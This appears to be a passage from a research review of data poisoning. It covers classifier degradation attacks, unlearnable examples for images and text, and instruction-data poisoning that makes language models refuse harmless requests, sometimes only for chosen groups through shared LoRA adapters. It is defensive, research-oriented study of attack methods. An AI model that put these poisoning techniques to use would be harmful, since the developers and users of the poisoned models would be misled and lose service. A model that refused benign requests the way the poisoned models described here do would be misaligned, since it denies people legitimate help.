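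Lu and colleagues changed the method by calculating the attacker's gradient without forming $H$ and by training a second network to produce all the poisoned images together instead of one at a time. They left the labels unchanged. The attack on the same convolutional network then took 75 hours and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a larger network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Flipping labels at the same rate lowered it by only 0.16 points.

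### Which models a poison budget can reach

These modest results could mean that the attacks were badly optimized or that clean data limit what poisoning can do. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguished between these explanations using model-targeted poisoning, in which the attacker first picks a bad set of parameters $w$ and then looks for data that would make training settle there. They created the bad parameters by directly corrupting those of a trained network.

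Training can settle at $w$ only if the average gradient there is zero. Write $g_c$ for the average gradient over the clean examples, $g_p$ for the average over the poisoned ones, and $\varepsilon$ for the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The condition is

$$g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p = 0.$$

At $\varepsilon = 3\%$, the average poisoned example has to pull 33 times as hard as the average clean one, in the opposite direction.

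Whether it can do so depends on the loss function. When a model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, one example can pull as hard as the attacker likes, so any target is reachable with any amount of poison. Logistic regression is different. Let $t$ be the target model's score for an example, positive if the model classifies it correctly. The example contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$ to the product $w \cdot g_p$, and that expression never falls below about $-0.278$. An example that the bad model already fits confidently has little loss left to reduce, so it barely pulls. An example that the bad model gets wrong pulls away from the target. The target is therefore out of reach unless

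$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{w \cdot g_c}{0.278}.$$

The product $w \cdot g_c$ is the rate at which the loss on clean data grows as the parameters are scaled up. Scaling them up makes the model more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. With a small budget, an attacker can only reach models for which this rate is very low, however cleverly they design the poison. With a budget of 3%, the rate can be at most 0.0083.

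The condition is necessary and sufficient for logistic regression if the attacker can use any input. For neural networks, a version of it is necessary but may not be sufficient. The provable threshold is lower with more than two classes, by a factor of about 4 for ten classes and about 11 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula anyway because it matched their experiments better.

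They also built an attack, Gradient Canceling, that adjusts the poisoned examples until the two sides of the condition nearly cancel. It did far better than their 2022 attack. The percentages in the column headings below are values of $\varepsilon$, and the drops are in percentage points:

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Drop at the target parameters | $\tau$ (two-class formula) |
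|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 108% |

To reach these targets, the attacker would need roughly as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Even the lower, provable thresholds are between 10% and 32%, so a 3% attack could not have produced the target models. But it still caused between a third and two thirds of the intended damage. The thresholds apply to reaching one chosen set of parameters, and an attacker who only wants a worse model can accept a different set.

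A large caveat to these figures is that Gradient Canceling could produce images with pixel values far outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean data, the drop for the convolutional network at 3% shrank from 9.6 points to 5.9. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, reran the attack on CIFAR-10 with only valid images, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

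Engstrom and colleagues' own attack was much stronger. It uses the exact gradient through an entire training run. To keep memory use manageable, they save the model's state at a few points and replay the stretches in between when needed. The attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a poison rate of 2.5%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. They retrained from a new random starting point, on newly shuffled data, at every step of the attack, so the effect did not depend on a single run.

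The Kearns and Li bound implies that corruption at this rate makes an error of only about 2.6% unavoidable in the worst case. Most of the damage therefore reflects a weakness in how this particular network learns, which the earlier attacks had failed to exploit. However, the attacker knew the training data and the training procedure, and that procedure had been modified because ordinary training gave gradients too erratic to use. When Engstrom and colleagues used the same poisoned images in an ordinary training run, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so this fairly small change to the setup removed about a quarter of the effect.

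### Why some datasets resist

The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of attack. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers, again with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. On any one dataset the attacks mostly performed alike, but the damage differed enormously between datasets. These are the results of the best attack on a linear SVM:

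| Dataset | Error before poisoning (%) | Increase in error (points) | Class separation relative to spread | Class separation relative to permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
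| Enron (spam filtering) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns contain the proposed explanation. Suya and colleagues measured the distance between the two class averages along the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. They compared that distance with the spread within each class and with the range in which the attacker may place poisoned examples. In the Enron data, the distance is only about 1% of the permitted range, so a poisoned email can lie far beyond any normal one and have a correspondingly large effect on the classifier.

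A short proof supports this. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the mixture, and the classifier learned from clean data is always one of the candidates. So the poisoned classifier's total loss cannot exceed what the clean classifier would get on the same mixture:

$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L_{clean} + \varepsilon\, \ell_{max}.$$

$L_{clean}$ is the clean classifier's loss on clean data, and $\ell_{max}$ is the largest loss it could have on any permitted example. The left side can be an error rate because every mistake adds at least 1 to the loss. With 3% poison, the bound allows an increase of at most 6 percentage points if $\ell_{max}$ is 2, and at most 60 if it is 20.

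Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to vulnerability. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the error before poisoning fell to 0.2%, but the best attack still raised it by 33.1 percentage points. The census data had by far the highest initial error but were among the hardest to poison. Suya and colleagues call the pattern a correlation, and their proofs cover only linear classifiers.

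If something similar holds for refusal, poisoning would most easily make the model refuse harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. A test set of these requests, such as XSTest, would then show damage before a set of everyday questions did. Results from linear classifiers suggest this prediction but can't confirm it.

### A pretrained network with a new last layer

Suya and colleagues suggested that better features, such as those from a pretrained network, might separate the classes more clearly and so make poisoning harder. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a system of this kind in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. A network pretrained on unlabeled images stays frozen and turns each image into a list of features, and the developer trains only a final linear layer, using poisoned data. The attacker knows the pretrained weights, the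 training data and the training procedure. This is the classical experiment closest to fine-tuning a language model.

With poison at 3%, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 29.5 points when the final layer trained on the same images as the pretrained network, and by 39.4 points when it trained on a different dataset. Networks trained from scratch lost much less accuracy, so a trustworthy pretrained model did not protect the system built on it. But the poisoned images looked like noise, and their pixel values were so large that a simple filter could catch them. When Lu and colleagues required the poison to resemble real images, the drops shrank to 2.5 and 4.4 points.

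They recovered some of the lost effect by splitting the task into three steps. They chose a bad final layer, worked out which features would lead training to it, and then searched for normal-looking images with those features. The last step is the same problem that Biggio and colleagues left open for email. Perturbing the whole training set was also much less effective against a frozen network.

For a language model, the smaller drops are probably the better guide. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot make a word a hundred times larger than normal the way Gradient Canceling inflates a pixel. The attacker can still insert gibberish, but it is about as conspicuous as an image of noise. The comparison is also imperfect because fine-tuning a language model usually changes many layers, which could help or hurt the attacker. Poisoned data can then alter the features themselves,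 but the attacker can no longer treat those features as known and fixed.

### From pixels to text

The discreteness of text makes gradient-based methods harder to apply, but not impossible. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses a gradient method to produce poisoned text for language-model pretraining. During optimization, each position in the text holds a set of probabilities over possible tokens, and the method draws real tokens from them only at the end. However, it has the very narrow aim of making the model learn one secret sequence that never appears in the training data.

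The compute needed for the inner training run depends on the training stage. Repeating a frontier model's pretraining for every update of the poison is infeasible. Instruction tuning takes much less compute, and Engstrom and colleagues calculated gradients through the instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They used these gradients to choose helpful training examples from a pool of about 270,000, which raised accuracy on a reasoning benchmark by 1.5 points over training on the whole pool.

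Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for an outsider. Every strong attack described here assumes the attacker knows the training data and procedure, and commercial developers rarely publish either in full. An outsider would have to optimize against a surrogate, and the evidence suggests this would work poorly. Poison built for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network, and even the 2025 attack lost part of its effect when the training procedure changed slightly.

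No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply this kind of bilevel optimization to the fine-tuning of a language model in order to make it worse in general. Some recent work shares the goal of general degradation:

- *Train in Vain* (2026) tests a way for owners of code datasets to stop others from training on them. Models fine-tuned on the poisoned code solved clearly fewer programming tasks once the poison rate reached 10%. In some of the tests they fell back to about the level of the model before fine-tuning, so the poison mostly prevented an improvement and did not destroy existing skills.
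- *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how gibberish and sudden switches of language in the pretraining data affect a model's predictions on clean text. The size of the effect depended on the size of the model and on how far training had progressed.

The most fundamental difference may be the objective. A bilevel attack on a language model would maximize the loss on held-out text, which means making good answers less probable. Nonsense, false statements and replies in the wrong language would all do this, and nothing in the objective would make a fluent, polite refusal more likely than any of them.

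### Lowering accuracy versus spreading one behavior

Lowering a classifier's accuracy on all inputs is difficult because nearly every clean example trains the model toward the correct answer. This is why the thresholds in the 2023 paper are so high. An attacker who wants more refusals has an easier starting point, because instruction-tuned models already refuse some requests and the poison only has to make them refuse a wider range.

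The clean gradient might be small for a model that refuses too much but is otherwise intact, especially if the clean data contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Under the canceling condition, a modest amount of poison could then be enough to produce such a model. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies calculated a threshold for this case.

One early experiment suggests that causing a specific error takes less poison than causing errors in general. Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried to make logistic regression read 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and the other digits were barely affected. Their general attack needed almost 6% poison to double the overall error rate.

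Language models can also learn a specific behavior without losing much general ability. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on particular tasks, 1% of the instruction-tuning data was poisoned. Across 12 models, scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of 1.0 point, and never by more than 3.4. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained a backdoor. The model kept most of its reasoning ability and did not refuse harmless questions when the trigger was absent. Both experiments limited the new behavior to certain tasks or triggers, so they do not show how much poison it would take to make a model refuse requests of every kind.

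Clean data still offer some protection, because every example that answers a harmless request trains the model not to refuse similar ones. But that protection can be weak. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the wording of the safety examples had a large effect on over-refusal even though ordinary instruction pairs made up most of the training data.

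## Unlearnable examples for images and for text

Clean examples limit the damage a small share of poisoned examples can do, so the largest effects in the field come from experiments that perturb every training example. This can reduce a network's accuracy from 95% to near chance. The usual motive is to protect the images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, mention a company that collected more than three billion face photographs without consent and used them to build commercial face recognition. Researchers use the term "unlearnable examples" for images that an owner has altered to prevent such use.

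This section uses "owner" for the party that poisons the data and "trainer" for the party whose model performs worse as a result. A countermeasure that restores the model's accuracy defends the trainer but reduces the owner's privacy.

### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, exploit the fact that a model learns from its errors. An example that the model already fits has almost no loss, so it hardly changes the parameters. They therefore add noise $\delta$ to each image $x$ that makes its correct label $y$ easier to predict:

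$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a network that the owner trains in order to make the noise, and $r$ is the most that any pixel value can change, usually 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Both steps reduce the same loss, so this min-min problem is much easier to solve than the bilevel problem behind gradient-based poisons. The owner trains the network briefly, adjusts the noise to lower the loss, and repeats until the network makes few errors on the noisy images. The noise can be different for every image or the same for a whole class.

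The test is how well a new network, trained only on noisy images, classifies clean ones. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images was 94.8% accurate. With separate noise for each image, accuracy fell to 19.9%, and with one pattern per class it fell to 16.4%. Random guessing would give 10%. The noise, which Huang and colleagues had made with a ResNet-18, also worked on three other architectures.

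An owner can also protect part of a dataset. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird images, the network failed to recognize birds but classified the other nine classes normally. They then altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained network identified them 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But a system built to judge whether two photographs show the same person still worked fairly well on the protected people, because it had learned to compare faces by training on everyone else's photographs, which the 50 people could not control.

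### Noise that raises the loss

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, got an even larger effect by raising the loss instead of lowering it. They trained a network on clean images, froze it, and adjusted each image to increase the network's loss as much as possible within the same pixel limit. Attackers normally use such images, called adversarial examples, to fool a finished model, but Fowl and colleagues used them, with their original labels, to train a new network. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 6.25%, compared with 94.56% after clean training.

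The method also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 36.6%, and to 1.5% when the noise pushed every image of a class toward the same wrong class.

Huang and colleagues had tried this kind of noise on individual images and reported that the network learned normally. They used 20 adjustment steps per image, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also allowed for the random cropping and flipping that trainers apply. Those differences may explain the conflicting results.

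### Shortcuts and misplaced features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the label means. Earlier researchers had found networks that recognized cows by the grass behind them, and language models that treated the word "not" as a sign of a negative label. Yu and colleagues proposed that unlearnable noise is an artificial shortcut that predicts the label so easily that the network learns little else.

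They tested this by training a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, on the noise alone, giving each noise pattern the label of its image. The model fit 100% of the error-minimizing patterns and 91.5% of the error-maximizing ones, while the same type of model reached only 49.9% on the clean images. The patterns were therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide nearly all of them by class, even though none of the methods had aimed for this.

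That result alone doesn't establish that separability causes the damage. So Yu and colleagues generated random patterns that were linearly separable by design, without training a network or looking at the images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these patterns was 13.5% accurate. Generating the patterns took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise. The patterns had to consist of small uniform blocks, because otherwise ordinary cropping and flipping removed most of the effect.

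The shortcut account explains error-minimizing noise well, but it does not fully explain error-maximizing noise. A network that had learned nothing about the images would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 by guessing. The 6.25% accuracy of a network trained on images with error-maximizing noise suggests that it had learned something real and was applying it wrongly.

Fowl and colleagues found good evidence that the noise contains real features of another class. When they pushed dog images toward "cat" but kept the label "dog", a network trained on them later classified clean cats as dogs. Training had attached cat features, invisible to people, to the wrong label. When they relabeled each altered image with the class it had been pushed toward, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The two explanations are compatible, since a feature can be easy to learn and also belong to another class.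 But they describe different failures, because the network either never learns the real features or learns them under the wrong label.

### Where protection fails

The simplest countermeasure is to add clean data. Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.9% when 80% of the CIFAR-10 images had error-minimizing noise and 20% were clean. Training on the clean images alone gave 84.3%, so the altered images did no harm but contributed very little. Fowl and colleagues found the same with error-maximizing noise. Training on only the clean 10% of the images gave an accuracy of 82.3%, and including the altered 90% raised it to 85.3%.

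This outcome is largely a success for an owner who only wants to keep their data from improving someone else's model, but an almost complete failure for an attacker who wants to ruin the model.

Adversarial training helps the trainer more, because it recovers information from the altered images. For each image, the trainer repeatedly looks for the small change that would most confuse the current network, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. The network then cannot rely on faint patterns, including the owner's noise. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to 79% against error-minimizing noise and 83% against error-maximizing noise. But it is slow, and it also reduces the accuracy of models trained on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76% to 48% for a larger network on ImageNet.

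*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that models can still learn from data with error-minimizing noise through adversarial training, because small adversarial changes can raise the training loss that the noise lowered. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such change, which adds a third layer to the optimization and makes it min-min-max.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, studied when a network starts to rely on the shortcut. In the first few epochs (passes through the data), a ResNet-18 learned both the real features and the noise, and its accuracy on clean images rose. After the third epoch, its training accuracy rose sharply and its accuracy on clean images collapsed. The first layers mattered most. When the researchers fixed those layers in advance with values from a cleanly trained network,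 the rest of the network learned much better from the noisy images than when they fixed the last layers instead.

Their countermeasure, staged training, tries to hold the network in that early phase. After each epoch, it measures how tightly the network's internal activations cluster by class, since unusually tight clusters are a sign of shortcut learning. If the clusters are too tight, training returns to the previous saved version and continues with lower learning rates, starting with the first layers. The full procedure also randomly changes the colors of the images and ends with a round of fine-tuning. These are the accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images:

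| Noise in the training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 88.2 | 93.8 |
| Error-minimizing | 19.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 21.9 | 48.2 | 78.9 |
| Random separable patterns | 13.7 | 22.2 | 79.7 |
| Error-maximizing | 6.8 | 73.8 | 85.1 |

Robust noise held up better against adversarial training, but staged training recovered most of the accuracy in every row. Adversarial training did slightly better than staged training against the original error-minimizing noise on this network. But across six architectures, adversarial training averaged 78.7%, compared with 88.5% for staged training.

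Timing also favors the trainer, because owners alter a photograph once, before posting it, and cannot update the copies that others have downloaded. A trainer who keeps those copies can wait for a better countermeasure.

### Partial and provable protection

Yu and Sakuma tried to make protection survive when clean data is added. Like the model-targeted attacks on neural networks, their method begins with a bad model and works backward. They train this destination model on clean data mixed with the owner's images, which carry random wrong labels. Then they adjust the noise on the correctly labeled images so that a network trained on the mixture follows the destination model's parameters step by step.

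With 40%, 60% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images altered, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 72.0%, 64.1% and 60.2%. All three figures are below the 82.3% that Fowl and colleagues got from a tenth of the dataset alone, so training on the altered images was worse than leaving them out. But the noise had to be about three times the usual size, at 25 steps per pixel. At 8 steps, accuracy was still 90.9% with 80% of the images altered. With only 20% altered, even the larger noise left accuracy at 88.4%.

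The evidence for this method is purely experimental, and Yu and Sakuma found a countermeasure that always worked in their tests. A trainer who collects images from several sources can train a separate model on each, then identify and discard the altered source because its model performs very badly. The owner's images still go unused, so an owner concerned about privacy gets what they wanted.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such tests with a guarantee in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, which appeared at a security conference in 2025. They were responding to a weakness they had found in error-minimizing noise. Fine-tuning a poisoned ResNet-18 on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 images raised its accuracy from about 10% to nearly 80%, even when they allowed only tiny changes to its parameters. It is surprising that a good network lies so close to the poisoned one, although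 the recovered accuracy alone is not surprising, since 10% of the images can train a good network from scratch.

The guarantee is an upper limit on the accuracy of classifiers near a surrogate, which the owner trains on the altered data. The owner adds random Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to the surrogate's parameters many times and records the accuracy of each noisy copy on clean images. The limit is the accuracy at the quantile

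$$\bar q = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose someone shifts the surrogate's parameters by any amount up to $\eta$ and then adds the same kind of random noise. Wang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $q$, the resulting classifier will be no more accurate than the limit. If $q$ is 90% and $\eta$ equals $\sigma$, then $\bar q$ is 98.9%, so the owner reports an accuracy that only about 1% of the noisy copies exceed.

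They also made noise that lowers this limit by optimizing it against randomly perturbed networks. Compared with earlier noise, it lowered the certified limit on ImageNet by up to 18.9% and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, by up to 54.4%.

The theorem does not cover a trainer whose parameters end up far from the surrogate's, which could easily happen with a different architecture or starting point. It also applies only to parameters drawn at random, whereas a trainer searches for good ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first gap and describe their certificate as a first step. The certificate does not guarantee to an owner that no one can learn from the data.

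### From pixels to sentences

Changes to text are visible, so in *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023), Li and Liu adapted the min-min objective by replacing whole tokens. They used the gradient of a model's loss to estimate which replacement would make the correct label easiest to predict, and alternated this search with training. The results contained simple patterns, which they also extracted for data owners to reuse. RegText, by Java, Shahid and Agarwal, inserts rare words associated with the task to create a false correlation. Both methods protect datasets for text classification, in which each text has a label from a fixed set.

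Neither method transfers well to large language models. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, applied both to six question-and-answer datasets and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.4% after training on the original text, 67.5% with Li and Liu's method and 67.6% with RegText. Adding five random tokens to the end of each input lowered accuracy slightly more than either method, to 66.7%. The edits were also easy to notice. On a three-point scale, human and AI raters gave Li and Liu's text 2.03 for fluency, compared with 2.93 for the original.

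Zhao and colleagues suggest that a low training loss means less for a model that has already learned a lot in pretraining. Their method, TextCloak, therefore measures the damage directly. One language model rewrites a batch of inputs but not their answers. A second model takes a training step on the rewritten batch and then answers clean questions. The first model gets a higher reward when the second does worse, and a penalty if the new text drifts in meaning or becomes less natural. Gradient-based poisons solve the same nested problem by computing a gradient through the training run, whereas TextCloak uses reinforcement learning.

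The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on original text | Fine-tuned on TextCloak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
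| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

The science and medical questions account for three quarters of the total drop. On both, the model scored far lower after fine-tuning than before, so fine-tuning had damaged an existing ability. On MMLU-Pro, RACE and MATH, the model still improved from training on the protected text, but less than it would have from the original. The change on HumanEval means little because the test set had only 32 problems.

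The rewritten text stayed readable. Raters scored it 2.94 for fluency and 2.91 for usefulness to a human reader, against 2.93 and 2.99 for the original. It was also more predictable than the original to GPT-2, an older language model. One published example is a geometry problem with an added short hint about an intermediate step, which few readers would find suspicious.

TextCloak also worked on models that Zhao and colleagues had not used to make the text, but these results are harder to interpret. On the science questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.2% to 59.7% with TextCloak and to 51.2% with five random tokens at the end of each input. For Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, the random tokens were also more harmful, but only slightly. Some of the damage may therefore come from a fragile fine-tuning setup rather than from TextCloak itself. The scoring may also be unreliable, because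 Phi-4 got only 18.6% on science questions with four options before fine-tuning. That is worse than guessing and suggests that the scoring missed correct answers in an unexpected format.

Zhao and colleagues tried several countermeasures, including paraphrasing, removing punctuation, converting text to lowercase and adversarial training. Adversarial training helped the most, but none removed the effect. TextCloak was weakest when the trainer updated all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set.

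Adding clean data did not help much either, unlike with images. In a test with 1,000 training examples, 200 protected ones lowered accuracy on the science questions from 91.7% to 49.2%, even though the other 800 were clean examples from the same dataset. When the clean examples came from a similar dataset, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. The shortcut account does not predict this, because a model with 800 clean examples should still learn the task, as image networks do. This model could also answer most of the questions before this training. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, and the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the 20% figure.

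### Losing a benefit and gaining a refusal

Unlearnable data mostly stop a model from improving, whereas refusal poisoning adds a behavior. When a trainer used altered bird images, the network failed only on birds. A poisoned language model that refuses too much fails on requests unlike any in the poisoned data. It could answer those requests before fine-tuning, so merely failing to learn from one dataset would not make it refuse them.

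The two settings differ just as much in how much of the training data one person controls. An owner can alter every photograph they publish, and the protection works best when the trainer has little other data. A contributor to an instruction-tuning dataset usually supplies a small share of it, and the image results suggest that unlearnable examples in such a share would not degrade the model.

TextCloak is closer to refusal poisoning because it works on instruction data, damages existing abilities and needs only a fifth of the examples. But it leaves every answer unchanged, so the model never sees a refusal during training. Zhao and colleagues tested each model only on the kind of question it had trained on, so their results don't show whether the damage spreads to other requests. They also measured only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer.

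The shortcut account still helps explain over-refusal. When a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, the shortcut is the violent verb. A network trained on images with unlearnable noise fails because clean test images lack the cue it relied on, whereas the over-refusing model fails because the cue is present in a harmless request and triggers the wrong response.

The experiments with error-maximizing noise are a better match. In them, a network trained on cat features labeled "dog" later classified real cats as dogs. Similarly, a language model trained on features of ordinary requests paired with refusals could refuse ordinary requests. This is only an analogy, since the image features were invisible pixel patterns and the networks had no pretraining.

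Dang and colleagues observed that their networks learned real features first and relied on the shortcut later, so a saved version from early in training was better than the final one. Fine-tuning could follow a similar course, with a model first learning to follow instructions and then overgeneralizing its refusals. None of these studies measured refusals during training, but a developer could check for the pattern by testing saved versions of a model on harmless requests.

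## Instruction data that teaches a model to refuse benign requests

An attacker who can write instruction data can replace good answers with refusals. This is more direct than using unlearnable examples, which leave the answers in the training data unchanged. Three studies have tested this attack. One made small open models refuse ordinary questions of all kinds, another fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial models, and the third limited the refusals to chosen topics. Developers have also accidentally caused much the same failure by training on too much safety data.

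### Refusals that come with an excuse

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) assumes an attacker who can add some examples to an instruction dataset but has no access to the model or its training. The poisons must be clean-label, which for text means grammatical responses that make sense as replies to the instruction. Shu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write refusals of harmless instructions, each with a reason suited to the instruction, and replaced the original answers with them.

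Shu and colleagues trained three of Meta's open OPT models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They used 52,000 training examples and poisoned between 1% and 10% of them (520 to 5,200). They then tested the models on 15,011 human-written instructions from a different dataset.

The researchers counted "informative" refusals, meaning responses that declined and gave a reason, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. The poisoned models refused questions they had never seen in training. One response declined to name the largest US state because the model could not browse the internet, and another declined to help with a broken air conditioner because the model had no access to it. A model trained on clean data answered the same questions well. Larger models were more vulnerable when the same researchers taught models to mention a brand, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned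 to refuse fastest.

For comparison, Shu and colleagues also tried a single fixed refusal sentence. The more often it appeared in the training data, the fewer informative refusals the models gave. Refusals without a reason did not count, so this decline doesn't show that the fixed sentence did less damage. The measure reflects how plausible the refusals were, not how many users each model turned away.

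The varied refusals also read well. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 3.68, slightly lower than the original answers' 3.90 and well below the fixed sentence's 8.32. At a 10% poison rate, a score for how closely responses matched their instructions fell only from 0.68 to 0.65 in the largest model. This kind of score barely drops when a model refuses, because a response explaining why it can't discuss aerodynamics is still about aerodynamics.

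The poisoned instructions came from a random sample of the dataset, which makes this the closest of the three studies to availability poisoning. It also makes the result a little puzzling. Suppose that a model treats all harmless requests alike, that a share $p$ of them carry refusals, and that the model refuses with probability $q$. The expected training loss for the choice between refusing and answering is

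$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$. At a 10% poison rate, such a model would refuse a tenth of requests if it drew its responses at random. Shu and colleagues instead always took the most likely next token, which should favor answering.

The models may have refused mainly those requests for which an excuse was easy to produce. Another possible explanation is that answers begin in many ways and refusals in only a few, so the most likely opening can be that of a refusal even when an answer is more likely overall. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

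### Ten examples and a commercial model

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, treated induced refusal as a denial-of-service attack, in which legitimate users lose access to a service. Much of their work concerns text inserted into a user's request, which is not poisoning. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on harmless requests paired with refusals. They then measured how often the models refused other harmless prompts, which covered general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension:

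| Model | Refusals without a trigger (10 training examples) | Refusals with a trigger (20 training examples) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 12.5% |

Availability poisoning produced a refusal rate of 57.4%. The 78% rate in the paper's introduction is for the version with a trigger.

The attacker apparently supplied the entire fine-tuning set, since Zhang and colleagues mention no data besides the ten examples. The poison rate would then be 100%, even though the number of examples is small. This fits the attackers they describe, such as an insider at the developer, a compromised fine-tuning service or someone who publishes a malicious dataset. We can infer little from the result about a person who contributes ten examples to a set of thousands.

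Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons better, but they did not test this, and the two models differ in many other ways. They also report no refusal rate for GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so even the 2.3% may not be due to the poison.

Oddly, the version with a trigger worked better, even though its training data also included requests with normal answers. The larger number of examples may have helped, or the contrast between refusals and normal answers may have made the pattern easier to learn.

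### Refusing only some people and subjects

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tried to make a model that refuses harmless requests about a chosen group but otherwise works normally. They trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that change a model's behavior without altering the original ones. People often share these adapters online, so an attacker could poison one and upload it.

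The main training set had 10,000 examples: 8,500 general instructions, 300 safety examples and 1,200 examples for the attack, a poison rate of 12%. Each run targeted either questions about men, questions about the US Democratic Party, questions from gamers or questions from lawyers. On average, Llama-2-7B refused 90.5% of harmless requests in the target group and about 2% of requests on other topics. Three other models refused 88% to 90% of the targeted requests. At a poison rate of 2%, or 200 examples, Llama-2-7B refused 68% of the targeted requests and Llama-3.1-8B refused 72%.

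This attack is selective, so it falls outside availability poisoning. The attacker wants the model to stay useful in general, and the model's scores for helpfulness and safety on unrelated requests held up. The nearest classical match is the experiment in which only the bird images carried unlearnable noise and the network failed only on birds. Al Mamun and colleagues did not use a conventional trigger, because the attacker never has to plant a phrase in anyone's input, but the name of the target group partly serves as one. The training data also contained normal answers to similar questions about other groups, which taught the model to refuse based on the group rather than the type of question.

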